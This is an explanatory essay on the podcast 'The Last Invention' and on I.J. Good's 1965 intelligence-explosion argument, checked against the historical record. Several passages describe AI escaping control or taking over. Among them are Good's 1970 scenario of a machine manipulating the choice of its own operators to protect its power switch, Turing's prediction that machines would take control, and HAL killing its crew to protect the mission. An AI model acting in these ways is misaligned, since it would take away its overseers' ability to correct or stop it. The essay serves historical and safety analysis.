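# "The Last Invention": Andy Mills's podcast and I.J. Good's 1965 claim

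## The podcast and where its title comes from

Longview's *The Last Invention* is a documentary podcast about the history of artificial intelligence (AI) and the current race to build machines more intelligent than people. Andy Mills reports the series and Gregory Warner hosts it. Its eight numbered episodes came out between 2 October and 20 November 2025 and run about seven hours in total. The title comes from a 1965 paper by the British mathematician I.J. Good, who wrote that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

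Mills founded the media company Longview with Matthew Boll. According to Longview, Mills co-created *The Daily*, the New York Times news podcast, and worked as a producer on the public radio programme *Radiolab*. Boll was on the original team at the podcast company Gimlet. Warner had reported from Russia, Afghanistan and East Africa and created the podcast *Rough Translation*.

The writer Sam Harris previewed the first episode on his own podcast, Making Sense, in an edition titled *The Last Invention* (2025). He recommended the series as an introduction to share with friends and family. His praise is not neutral, because Mills interviewed him and he has long warned about the dangers of AI. But he did say that Mills and Warner represent both sides of the controversy in a way that he does not.

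Mills planned four episodes, at one point thought he would need fifteen, and ended with eight. He said this to the technology podcaster Geoff Nielson in Digital Disruption's *How AI Will Save Humanity* (2025), an interview published four days after the last numbered episode. He also said that Longview's general method is to take something people are arguing about now and ask how they got there. For AI, that meant going back to the 1940s.

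### AGI, superintelligence and the three camps

Mills starts most conversations about the series by explaining that the AI companies think they are making artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a system that can learn to do nearly any intellectual task a person can. Unlike a chess program, which only plays chess, an AGI could learn chess and then learn to be a doctor or a chief executive. In episode 1, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, tells Mills that most of the people closest to the technology would be surprised if AI took more than about three years to become better than humans at almost all cognitive tasks. Roose says that ten years earlier, people at the biggest technology companies were laughed at for talking about AGI.

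Superintelligence is the current word for what Good called an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Longview's writers sometimes shorten it to ASI, for artificial superintelligence. An AGI would only match people at intellectual work. Many of those who expect AGI think it would lead to superintelligence, since a machine that can do any intellectual job can also do AI research and help design its successor. Good called the resulting rapid growth in machine intelligence an "intelligence explosion".

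Mills and his guests do not always distinguish AGI from superintelligence. Roose agrees in episode 1 that the companies are building a kind of digital super mind, able to do anything a human could "and more". Mills told Digital Disruption that the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, pitched AGI to investors in 2010 as the automation of everything the human mind can imagine "and then beyond". Both descriptions extend past AGI to superintelligence. The difference matters for the title because Good's claim was about a machine far beyond human ability, and one that only equalled people might still leave them plenty to invent.

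The people Mills interviewed disagree about what to do about AI. He found eight or nine ways of sorting their opinions and settled on the three camps he thought most influential. The doomers, a name many of them dislike, want people to stop building superintelligence because they believe it could lead to human extinction. The accelerationists want AI as fast as possible because they think the benefits will be enormous and the fears are overblown. The scouts, a name Mills chose, expect AGI to come and want society to prepare for it now.

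In Mills's account, the scouts share the doomers' fear and much of the accelerationists' hope, but he does not regard them as a midpoint between the two camps. He says they differ from the doomers mainly in thinking it is probably too late to stop. He told Nielson that he had leaned towards the doomers and scouts in the spring of 2025, as he got deeper into the reporting. By November he found all three visions of the future compelling and had decided to keep an open mind.

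All three camps assume that people can build such a machine, and probably soon. The main run has no episode for sceptics. Mills said he left them out because they were not doing much to shape the conversation closest to the technology. He said he would return to them, and did in February 2026.

### The episodes

The first five episodes mostly tell a history, and the last three give the camps a turn each.

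| No. | Title | Released | Minutes | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ready or Not | 2 October 2025 | 36 | A tip about a Silicon Valley plot, and the race to AGI |
| 2 | The Signal | 2 October 2025 | 54 | Alan Turing's predictions, his test, and the science fiction that followed |
| 3 | Playing the Wrong Game | 9 October 2025 | 51 | Game-playing machines, and the outsiders who changed how machines learn |
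| 4 | Speedrun | 16 October 2025 | 62 | How people who feared AGI came to race for it |
| 5 | Contact | 23 October 2025 | 52 | The months after the release of ChatGPT |
| 6 | The AI Doomers | 6 November 2025 | 57 | The case for stopping |
| 7 | The Scouts | 13 November 2025 | 55 | The case for preparing |
| 8 | The Accelerationists | 20 November 2025 | 54 | The case for speed |

Mike Brock, a former technology executive, gave Mills the story told in episode 1. Brock alleged that a faction in Silicon Valley meant to replace the United States government with AI, beginning with its human staff. Mills could not confirm some of the claims, and others did not hold up when he looked into them. But his calls led him to the accelerationists, who were saying publicly that they hoped to automate nearly every job, inside and outside government. Warner and Mills use the story of the alleged conspiracy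 to introduce this public debate.

Several guests appear in more than one episode. Geoffrey Hinton speaks in three and Yoshua Bengio in four. Both scientists helped create modern machine learning and now warn about it. Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company and wants development to stop, appears in four.

After November the series became a looser collection of interviews and standalone reports. Longview released a conversation with the columnist Ezra Klein in December 2025 and one with Steve Bannon, the right-wing broadcaster, in January 2026. In the sceptics' episode, released on 20 February, Mills divides sceptics into people who think AI is a con by the technology industry, people who think today's language models cannot reach AGI without new ideas, and people who think AI is powerful but will spread slowly through institutions. In April Longview released a report from its other podcast,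 *Reflector*, on a computer that runs on living human brain cells, and an interview with a man charged with attempting to kill Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

By September 2026 the feed carried stories on other subjects. On the 10th, Longview used it for the first part of "Street Fight", a series about the history of homelessness. The programme about AI consists of the eight numbered episodes and the handful of AI items after them.

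### I.J. Good

Irving John Good (1916–2009) was a statistician who spent much of his early career on secret work. He took a doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge in 1941 and joined Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, the same year. There he worked on the German navy's Enigma cipher with Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science. Much of the job was statistical, because the codebreakers had to judge how strongly a piece of evidence favoured one possible setting of the cipher machine over another. Weighing evidence remained central to Good's work for the rest of his life. He later moved to the section that used Colossus, an early electronic computer, against German teleprinter ciphers.

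After the war Good spent some time at the University of Manchester, where engineers were building one of the first computers to hold its program in memory, and then returned to government codebreaking. He developed an idea of Turing's into the Good–Turing estimate, which statisticians still use to estimate the chance that the next item in a sample will be of a kind not yet seen. When his paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" appeared in 1965, he held posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. Two years later he moved to Virginia Tech, where he was a professor until he retired in 1994.

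### The phrase in the series and before it

Longview's description of the feed ends with the race to build "what may be humanity's last invention". It doesn't name Good, who wrote of the last invention that people *need* make, meaning that the machine would do the inventing from then on. Without "need", the phrase can also mean that nobody will be left to invent anything. Longview probably wanted both meanings, since the same sentence mentions "competing visions of utopia and apocalypse".

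The Last Invention's two-minute trailer, *Introducing* (15 September 2025), uses Good's words. Warner tells listeners that the people who worked on the first computers "were already warning us to get ready for this moment". The trailer then gives the opening line of Good's paper without naming a speaker: "the survival of humanity depends on the early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine. (Good wrote "the survival of man".) In the next line, "they" call this machine "mankind's last invention". The description of the first computer people fits Good fairly well, though he was a mathematician among the engineers. The word "warning" fits his opening sentence less well, because that sentence, taken by itself, is a reason to build the machine quickly.

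In episode 1, Warner and Mills explain the idea behind the title without mentioning Good or saying that the idea dates from 1965. They describe AI that builds better AI, and they play a clip of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading doomer, who fears "the AI that builds the AI that is smarter than us". Good's claim depends on this step, because a machine makes human inventors unnecessary only if it can improve on itself.

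The second episode, "The Signal", came out a minute after the first and covers the early history. Longview's description begins with Turing, who predicted in 1951 that machines might one day surpass human intelligence and "take control". The episode's notes recommend books by the journalist Karen Hao and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. None of the notes to episodes up to April 2026 link to Good's paper.

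In his long conversation with Digital Disruption, Mills talks about Turing, the AI laboratories of the 1960s and Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but he does not explain the title or mention Good. The published topics for two of his other interviews do not include Good either. The list for The Fifth Column's *Destroy All Robots…Before They Destroy US* includes "The last invention is…a new species", which is closer to Mills's habit of comparing AGI to a new form of life than to anything about inventors. The agenda for The Dispatch's *Will AI Destroy Humanity* includes Turing and the birth of AI. The link between the title and the 1965 paper therefore rests on the trailer, where Good's opening line comes just before the words "mankind's last invention".

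The trailer shows that the makers knew at least the opening line of Good's paper. It is harder to tell whether they took the title directly from Good, because the phrase had been in circulation for years. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted Good's sentence, including its condition, in a 1993 essay on what he called the technological singularity. In 2013 the American documentary maker James Barrat published *Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*, a book about the dangers of AI whose subtitle gives the phrase its darker meaning. Bostrom quoted Good in *Superintelligence* the following year, and in a 2015 TED talk he called machine intelligence the last invention that humanity will ever need to make. Longview lists Bostrom's book in the notes to the first two episodes, and he is a guest in the second, so Mills may well have got the phrase through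 him.

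## What Good argued in 1965 and what the series keeps of it

Good developed his paper from two talks, one in Los Angeles in October 1962 and the other at a meeting of electrical engineers in January 1963. He finished a draft that April, amended it slightly in May 1964, and published it in the yearbook *Advances in Computers* in 1965.

The podcast's trailer quotes the opening line of Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which is about human survival. Good gave no reason for that line. In the next sentence he turned to the brain, because he thought people would have to understand it, or human thought, or both, before they could design an ultraintelligent machine. Much of the paper is about how groups of neurons might store concepts, and the argument behind the podcast's title takes up one paragraph.

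### From the definition to the last invention

flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* reprints that paragraph in full. The paragraph starts by defining an ultraintelligent machine. Such a machine has to surpass people at "all the intellectual activities", so one that beat every mathematician and chess player but could not design a circuit would not qualify.

Good then argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any person. He wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

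Good concluded that the machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People could therefore stop inventing only if the machine cooperated, and Good did not say how likely that was.

Writers often leave the condition out. The quotation site organism.earth prints the sentence with a full stop after "make". In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his 2013 book, Barrat complained that people who quote the paragraph almost always drop both the condition and the paper's opening line.

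Good himself dropped the condition at the end of the paper. He concluded that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century and that it would be the last invention people need make, since it would lead to an intelligence explosion. He may have been summarising. Taken literally, though, his forecast implies that the machine will more likely than not be docile, because only a docile machine would be the last necessary invention. The intelligence explosion, which he gave as his reason, does not support that implication.

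### The forecast and the bet on neural networks

No one had built an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Good had expected the step from human-level AI to ultraintelligence to be short. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, because people could make human brains more easily by having children. In a passage that Barrat quotes, Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could get ultraintelligence for double the cost. The passage does not explain why doubling the cost would be enough. If Good was right that the step is short, the difference between AGI and superintelligence, which Mills and his guests often blur, would not matter for long.

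His guess about the kind of machine has held up much better. Good believed that the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's most capable AI systems are very large artificial neural networks. He started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's proposal that a concept corresponds to a "cell assembly", a group of neurons that have come to fire together. Good modified this idea by dividing assemblies into smaller groups that the brain could reuse in many different assemblies. He also expected the machine to be "ultraparallel", with a huge number of parts working at once. Electronic parts might run a million times faster than neurons, but he did not think speed alone would be enough.

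Good's guess was only about the first ultraintelligent machine. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and he declined to predict what principles they would use.

### Whether the explosion follows

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), treated Good's paragraph as the basic statement of the argument and set out the premises it needs. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as people, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one far beyond that. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Unlike Good, who wrote "unquestionably," Chalmers allowed that something could prevent each step, such as a disaster or a decision not to build the next machine.

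The second premise depends on how people reach human-level AI. According to a summary on the forum GreaterWrong, *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, Chalmers expects them to use an extendible method, one they can improve to get a more intelligent machine. Programming and machine learning would probably qualify, but copying a human brain into a computer might not, because a faithful copy need not be smarter than the original. The third premise comes from Good's own reasoning.

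Chalmers relies on a "proportionality thesis" to get from AI+ to AI++, which holds that greater intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines. Good did not state this assumption, but without something like it the explosion can stall. Good's definition ensures that the first ultraintelligent machine is better than any person at designing machines, but it does not settle how much better each later machine will be.

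If intelligence could be measured on a single scale and each machine designed a successor 50% better than itself, ability after ten generations would be about 58 times the starting level (1.5 to the tenth power). If the gain instead halved each time, from 50% to 25% to 12.5%, every machine would still improve on the one before, but the total would never pass about 2.4 times the starting level. The table adds a case in between, where the gains shrink more slowly.

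| Generations after the first machine | Gain stays at 50% | Gains of 50%, 33%, 25%, 20% and so on | Gain halves each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 58 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| Without end | No ceiling | No ceiling | 2.4 |

If the gains add up to a finite amount, as 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on do, ability levels off. If the sum grows without limit, so does ability, though perhaps slowly. In the middle column, each generation adds only half of the first machine's ability, which is steady progress rather than an explosion.

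The time between generations also matters. If every generation takes a year, the machines in the first case become 58 times as able in a decade. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, the same ten generations take 1,023 years.

Good's definition compares the machine only with individuals ("any man however clever"), which leaves another gap. Large teams design computers, and a machine that outdoes the best engineer may not outdo a company with thousands of engineers. Many copies of the machine working together might, if people could afford to run them, but that is a further assumption.

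All of this weakens the case for the explosion more than the case for the "last invention." Good's first machine already far surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including inventing. Even if its successors stalled at 2.4 times its ability, people would have little reason to resume inventing things themselves. The version Warner and Mills give in episode 1 starts with AI that matches people and then builds better AI. It depends more on runaway improvement than Good's does, because without it the machines might stay close to the human level.

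### Who makes the machine docile

Episode 2 splits Good's sentence in two, presenting the last invention first and the need for docility as a separate, later remark. It also changes the order of events, because in its version people have to make the machine docile before it arrives. Good wrote that the machine would tell people how to control it, which means that they would build it without fully knowing how to control it. Mills's phrase "final mistake" has no equivalent in Good's paragraph.

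Good's version is close to circular. To trust the machine's advice on how to control it, people would need to know that it was answering honestly and not protecting itself. A machine that reliably did so would already be under a good deal of control. Good's paragraph does not explain who would make the machine that docile in the first place, or how. Episode 2 gives that job to people. This is a sensible account of what the condition requires, but it leaves out the strangest part of Good's idea, that people would depend on the machine to tell them how to control it.

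flyingpenguin objects to the word "docile" itself, which recalls the language of men who thought it dangerous to educate women or enslaved people. The comparison assumes that the machine would have interests of its own which control would violate. Good did not discuss that in the paragraph. He was concerned with whether people would be safe.

Good had earlier taken a view much nearer to the podcast's. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), the text of a lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958, he wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". That leaves people to set the machines' aims, whereas the 1965 condition concerns what the machine will tell its makers once it exists.

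Good returned to the problem several times. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser (writing as lukeprog, 2012) quotes a 1970 paper in which Good answered people who wanted to keep control of the power switch. Good wrote that the machine could recommend its own operators and advise paying them well. It could pick older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He concluded that people should watch the machines' "motivation" as they watch that of politicians. He also hoped for an association to consider the subject, and for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980.

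In 1982 Good suggested that one approach to the problems of ethics might be to build an ultraintelligent machine first and then have it solve them, since philosophers had not done so in 2,500 years. This has the same weakness as the 1965 condition, because people would have to rely on the machine's answers before they knew its ethics were sound.

### The motives the series gives him

The series attributes Good's interest in the machine to his fears about nuclear war, population and pollution, but the 1965 paper only weakly supports this. In the passage that comes closest to stating a motive, which Barrat quotes, Good wrote that the machines would create social problems but might solve them, along with the problems created by "microbes and men". "Microbes" means disease, and "men" could include war and pollution, but Good did not say so.

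Good does discuss population in a chapter he wrote in 1962, "The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence", but there overpopulation is a result of building intelligent machines, which makes it a poor reason for wanting them. He expected the machines to cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, while the simpler robots they designed would put people out of work. The machines would then have to give useful political and economic advice to make up for the trouble they had caused.

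Barrat gives a list much like the podcast's, writing that Good felt people were beset by the nuclear arms race, pollution, war and other problems, and could survive only with better thinking. This is Barrat's interpretation, and he quotes nothing from Good that names the arms race or pollution as a reason. He also suggests that Good may have been responding to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the assassination of President Kennedy. But Good had already described the intelligence explosion at IBM in 1958, so neither event can have given him the idea. Kennedy's death, in November 1963, also came seven months after the first draft of the 1965 paper.

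The evidence that Good had nuclear war in mind is stronger than for the other two, because he said he had written the opening line during the Cold War. But he made that remark more than thirty years afterwards, and it does not explain how the machine was supposed to save anyone.

### Whether Good published the idea first

Good has a strong claim to have published the idea first, but he did so in a 1959 IBM lecture, not in 1965. The lecture was mostly about the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. Good was fairly sceptical about it. He noted that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems, and Good had trouble telling from the publications what the experiments had shown. But he thought the approach worth pursuing alongside programs for chess, logic and geometry.

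On the last page of the text, Good described a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that was good enough to design a better one. An "explosion" would then occur, in which machines would take over all the problems of science and technology and people would no longer have to work. The result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. The text already contained the ideas of an "ultraintelligent machine" and a "last invention", though Good had not yet used those terms.

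In the lecture, Good also gave a reason to expect a sudden change. He thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came near a "critical size", so there would be a very short period between having no very good machine and having a great many. He therefore wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain, if built within a hundred years at all, would take 20 years multiplied or divided by 1.5, or about 13 to 30 years.

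IBM printed the lecture in June 1959, so Barrat's dates for these events are too late. He says IBM asked Good in 1960 to evaluate the Perceptron, and he traces the idea of an intelligence explosion to talks Good gave two years later.

Others had come close before him. lukeprog quotes lectures from 1949 in which the mathematician John von Neumann described a critical level of complexity below which machines that build other machines can produce only simpler ones. Above it, each could produce something more complex and more capable than itself, and the process could become "explosive". Von Neumann was describing self-reproducing machines in general, not intelligence specifically. In 1951 Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip people quickly, but in the passage lukeprog quotes he does not describe them designing their successors. Both men were giving talks, and von Neumann's lectures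 came out as a book only in 1966, after his death.

Good gave three references for the explosion in his 1965 paragraph about it, and did not present it as a new discovery. He also remarked that people seldom made the point outside science fiction.

### From survival to extinction

In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society, a professional body for computer engineers, gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award. He wrote a short autobiography in the third person for the occasion, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. His longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, later gave a copy to Barrat, who published part of it.

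In it, Good quoted the opening line of the 1965 paper and wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". The changed line means that building the machine early would lead to human extinction. He thought international competition made a machine takeover impossible to prevent, and he called people lemmings.

This was a smaller change than Barrat suggests when he treats it as a late reversal, having previously grouped Good with the optimists. Good had named extermination as a possible outcome in his IBM lecture, and by 1970 he was writing about a world in which machines had made people redundant and finally extinct. He wrote that such a world would have no value if the machines were not conscious. He still preferred it to the many human societies in which a few had lived in luxury and most in misery, because he thought those had negative value.

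By 1998 Good expected a different outcome. In 1965 he had forecast a machine that would free people from having to invent. Now he suspected that it would destroy them, and he no longer thought they could choose to stop, because countries were competing with each other. Episodes 1 and 2 leave this out, although listeners to a series about a race to build AGI would recognise his reason.

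## The series' history of AI, from Turing to HAL, against the record

Episode 2 of The Last Invention opens with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, then goes back to 1940, when German submarines were cutting Britain's supply lines across the Atlantic. Mills describes the machine that Alan Turing and his colleagues built to break the Enigma code. He says that in the middle of the war Turing was already imagining that such a machine would one day think for itself. This is plausible, since Good and Donald Michie, another codebreaker, both remembered talking with Turing at Bletchley Park about machines that could play chess. The surviving documents start slightly later. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) cites a February 1946 proposal for an electronic calculator in which Turing asked whether the machine could play chess.

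### Turing's test

Max Tegmark, who teaches machine learning at MIT, tells Mills that the Turing test was a canary in a coal mine, and Mills calls it "a warning shot to the future". Tegmark says Turing expected machines to take control, thought this was far off, and gave later generations a way to tell when it was near. It would be near once a machine could master language and knowledge as well as people do.

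Turing described the test in a 1950 paper, and in a separate text in 1951 he predicted that machines would take control. The 1950 paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, opens with the question "Can machines think?" Turing thought the question "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with one about a game. A man and a woman in another room answer an interrogator's questions in writing. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper, he described a version in which the machine competes against a man.

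Warner describes the Turing test as a chat with one unseen partner, who may be a person or a machine. In Turing's version, the interrogator questions both a person and a machine and has to say which is which, so the machine must compete with a real person.

Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questioning, compared with 50% by guessing. He also predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Language models now pass the test, as Gonçalves points out in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), though it took more than seventy years.

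Turing did not present the test as an alarm in the 1950 paper. He came closest to Tegmark's subject in discussing what he called the "heads in the sand" objection, that thinking machines would be so dreadful that people should hope they are impossible. He did not think this needed refuting and suggested consolation instead, perhaps in the transmigration of souls.

The origin of the test also counts against Tegmark's reading. Turing had preferred chess as a test of machine intelligence until, in Gonçalves's reconstruction, two critics at Manchester in 1949 changed his mind. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued that language set people apart from other animals, and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi dismissed chess because anyone could write down its rules. Jefferson also imagined a real tortoise finding a mechanical one "a disappointing mate", which may have given Turing the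 idea of putting a real person beside the machine. If Gonçalves is right, Turing chose conversation to meet his critics' demands, not because he thought a machine that could talk would soon take over.

### The prediction that machines would take control

The prediction comes from a talk Turing gave in about 1951, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", which Gonçalves (2023) quotes at length in *Irony with a Point*. Turing asked his audience to assume "for the sake of argument" that intelligent machines were possible. He said the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so they would soon outstrip people. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Tegmark tells Mills that Turing thought this was the default outcome, which is a fair paraphrase as long as listeners know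 that Turing had first assumed the machines could exist. Turing did not mention his test in this passage.

Tegmark also says that Turing was "pretty chill" and told people not to worry. Turing (1951) was less reassuring in *Can digital computers think?*, a talk the BBC broadcast on 15 May. He said that people would feel "greatly humbled" even if they could keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and said it could certainly cause anxiety. If it came at all, he said, it would almost certainly be within the next thousand years.

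Those dates do not suggest that one event would closely follow the other. Turing expected machines to do well in the test by about 2000, and in 1952 he predicted success in such a test in about the 2050s, but he allowed a millennium for the danger to arrive. He did think, however, that machines would quickly overtake people once they had begun to think. If passing the test marks the beginning of machine thought, it is reasonable to infer that passing it is a warning signal, but that inference is Tegmark's rather than Turing's.

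It is also unclear how seriously Turing meant the prediction. Jack Copeland, who edited a collection of Turing's papers, called it "comic-strip stuff". The philosopher Diane Proudfoot described Turing's attitude as gentle mockery with a serious edge. Gonçalves thinks that Turing believed such machines were possible and used them to satirise intellectuals who feared losing their position. Turing did say in the "Heretical Theory" talk that intellectuals would oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs.

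Mills acknowledges that people still argue over whether Turing was issuing a warning. He says Turing was a contrarian, not a moralist, and was matter-of-fact in most of his lectures. Many of the people Mills interviewed thought it a mistake to call Turing either a doomer or an accelerationist.

Robin Hanson, an economist and former AI researcher, gives Mills a different explanation of the test. Academics often refuse to discuss an idea until someone defines its terms, he says, so Turing offered a definition precise enough that they could not dismiss the idea of thinking machines as too vague. Hanson calls this a rhetorical device to make people take the possibility seriously.

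His reading fits the documents better than Tegmark's. Turing admitted in the paper that he had no very convincing positive arguments and called two of his paragraphs "recitations tending to produce belief". Robin Gandy, his former student and close friend, later wrote that Turing intended the paper as propaganda, and remembered him reading parts of it aloud, sometimes with a giggle.

Mills adds that the test is as much about people as about machines. Turing had written in 1948 that whether we regard something as intelligent depends partly on "our own state of mind and training". Gonçalves makes the related point that, because the interrogators were to be ordinary people, a machine could pass only when public opinion had changed. He does call the test an "early warning", but he means a warning that computers have become hard to tell from people, not that they are about to take control.

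Mills says in the episode that Turing often went as far as saying the machines would "deserve our respect", but this quotation looks doubtful. The phrase is in neither the 1950 paper nor the passages about machines taking control. It may be a loose memory of a 1947 lecture in which Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine, meaning that people should not expect it to be both intelligent and infallible.

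### Dartmouth and the two camps

Mills then turns to the United States, where scientists met at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in the summer of 1956. He names John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, and Claude Shannon, who invented information theory. These four had written the proposal for the meeting. It is dated 31 August 1955 and has "artificial intelligence" in its title, so the term is about a year older than the meeting.

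The journalist Karen Hao tells Mills that McCarthy first tried the name "automata studies" and then looked for something more exciting that would attract money. McCarthy and Shannon did edit a book titled *Automata Studies*. McCarthy later gave another reason for the new name. He wanted to keep his distance from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, and to avoid either following its founder, Norbert Wiener, or arguing with him.

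Mills says many of the scientists at Dartmouth knew Turing personally and a lot of them had corresponded with him. There is evidence of contact for only a few. Shannon visited Turing in Manchester in October 1950. In May 1953 Shannon and McCarthy wrote to ask him to contribute to their book, and Turing declined because he was working on the mathematics of how living things take shape. Turing had written to the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby in 1946, and one participant lists Ashby among those who came to Dartmouth. Gonçalves reports no contact between Turing and either Minsky or Rochester.

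Turing's influence is easier to show than his friendships. The Dartmouth proposal set the goal of making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human, a definition Gonçalves traces to Turing's test.

According to Mills, the researchers split "right away" over how human intelligence works. Hao explains the two sides. The symbolists thought people are intelligent because they know things, so they wanted to write knowledge into machines as rules and symbols. The connectionists thought people are intelligent because they can learn, so they wanted machines to learn from data. Mills compares the first kind of machine to a human expert and the second to a toddler. Warner suggests the toddler would be harder to predict, and Mills agrees that it would be far less controllable.

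Turing had proposed something like the toddler in 1950. He thought a machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage to play his game well, and he could write about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people would need fifty years to write a program for an adult mind. He suggested starting instead with a much simpler "child machine" and teaching it, partly with rewards and punishments. He also anticipated Warner's worry, since he expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside it.

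But Turing did not choose between rules and learning. He thought the child machine could be as simple as possible or have a complete system of logic built in from the start, and he treated these as two versions of the same project.

The researchers at Dartmouth had not yet divided into two hostile camps either. Their proposal listed networks of artificial neurons as a topic, and Minsky, later a leading symbolist, had built a neural-network machine in 1951. The rivalry grew after 1958, when Frank Rosenblatt publicised his Perceptron, which Good discussed in his IBM lecture. It intensified in 1969, when Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on the limits of perceptrons. The expert systems that Hao associates with the symbolists date from the mid-1960s onwards.

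Mills is right that the disagreement has roots in 1956, because the proposal leaned towards the symbolists. It was based on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Gonçalves contrasts this with Turing's view that machines would learn mainly from experience.

Mills says the money arrived after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. This is broadly correct. The Rockefeller Foundation, a private charity, had paid for Dartmouth but gave only about half of what the organisers asked for. In 1958 the American government responded to Sputnik by creating the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which became the main source of money for AI but did not start making large grants for it until about 1963. Sputnik greatly increased military support for the field, but some of that support came earlier. The air force paid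 for much of the research at the RAND Corporation, where in 1955 and 1956 Allen Newell was helping to write a program that proved theorems.

### Early warnings

Nick Bostrom says in the episode that the pioneers of AI hardly considered what would happen if they succeeded. Mills presents Good as the "one guy" who had serious concerns. Bostrom's claim is about half right, and Mills's is wrong.

The oldest warning in lukeprog's timeline is from 1863, when Samuel Butler published "Darwin among the Machines" in a New Zealand newspaper. Butler wrote that "we are ourselves creating our own successors," expected people to become the inferior race, and recommended destroying every machine. He was a satirist playing with Darwin's new theory of evolution, and it is hard to tell how much of this he meant. But he developed the idea in *Erewhon* in 1872, and several people in the early history of AI took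 it up.

Turing had certainly thought about what would happen if people succeeded in building intelligent machines. In June 1949, after *The Times* printed his remarks about machines competing with the human intellect, a Benedictine monk wrote to the paper urging responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme. The monk mentioned the people in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, who had guarded themselves against their machines. Two years later Turing cited the same book when he predicted that machines would take control. He may have been less alarmed by this than Good later became.

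Shannon, one of the four organisers of Dartmouth, wrote in 1953 that he found Butler's chapters on machines "disturbingly prophetic". This shows that the possibility had occurred to at least one of the founders, though it is a single remark in a technical article, and Shannon did not turn it into a safety research programme.

Wiener went much further in "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", a 1960 article in *Science*. He argued that learning machines could develop strategies their programmers did not foresee, and used game-playing programs as his example, one of which could already beat its programmer at draughts. He wrote that if a machine acted too fast for people to interfere, they would have to be sure beforehand that its purpose was the one they really wanted. He compared the danger to old stories in which magic grants a wish literally and the wisher regrets it.

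Wiener's argument assumes less than Good's, because a machine could be dangerous in this way without being generally more intelligent than people, as long as it was fast and its makers had described their aim badly. Wiener also put the responsibility on people before the machine starts, whereas Good's condition relies on the machine's advice.

Arthur Samuel, who wrote the draughts program and had been at Dartmouth, published a reply in *Science* a few months later. He wrote that a machine has no will of its own and that its apparent intentions are those of its programmer. So a leading scientific journal had carried a dispute about the control of machines five years before Good's paper on ultraintelligence. Good's distinctive contribution was the idea of the intelligence explosion.

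Bostrom's criticism still applies to most of the founders' research. As Gonçalves notes, Turing and Wiener stressed that machines could make people unnecessary for most white-collar work, while the founders of AI did not. The Dartmouth proposal discussed machines that might improve themselves, but as a topic for study, not as a danger.

### Good and HAL

HAL 9000 is the computer that runs a spaceship in Stanley Kubrick's 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It kills most of the crew and refuses to open the door for the surviving astronaut because it believes he will endanger the mission. "The Last Invention" credits Good with the idea of a machine that kills in pursuit of its mission.

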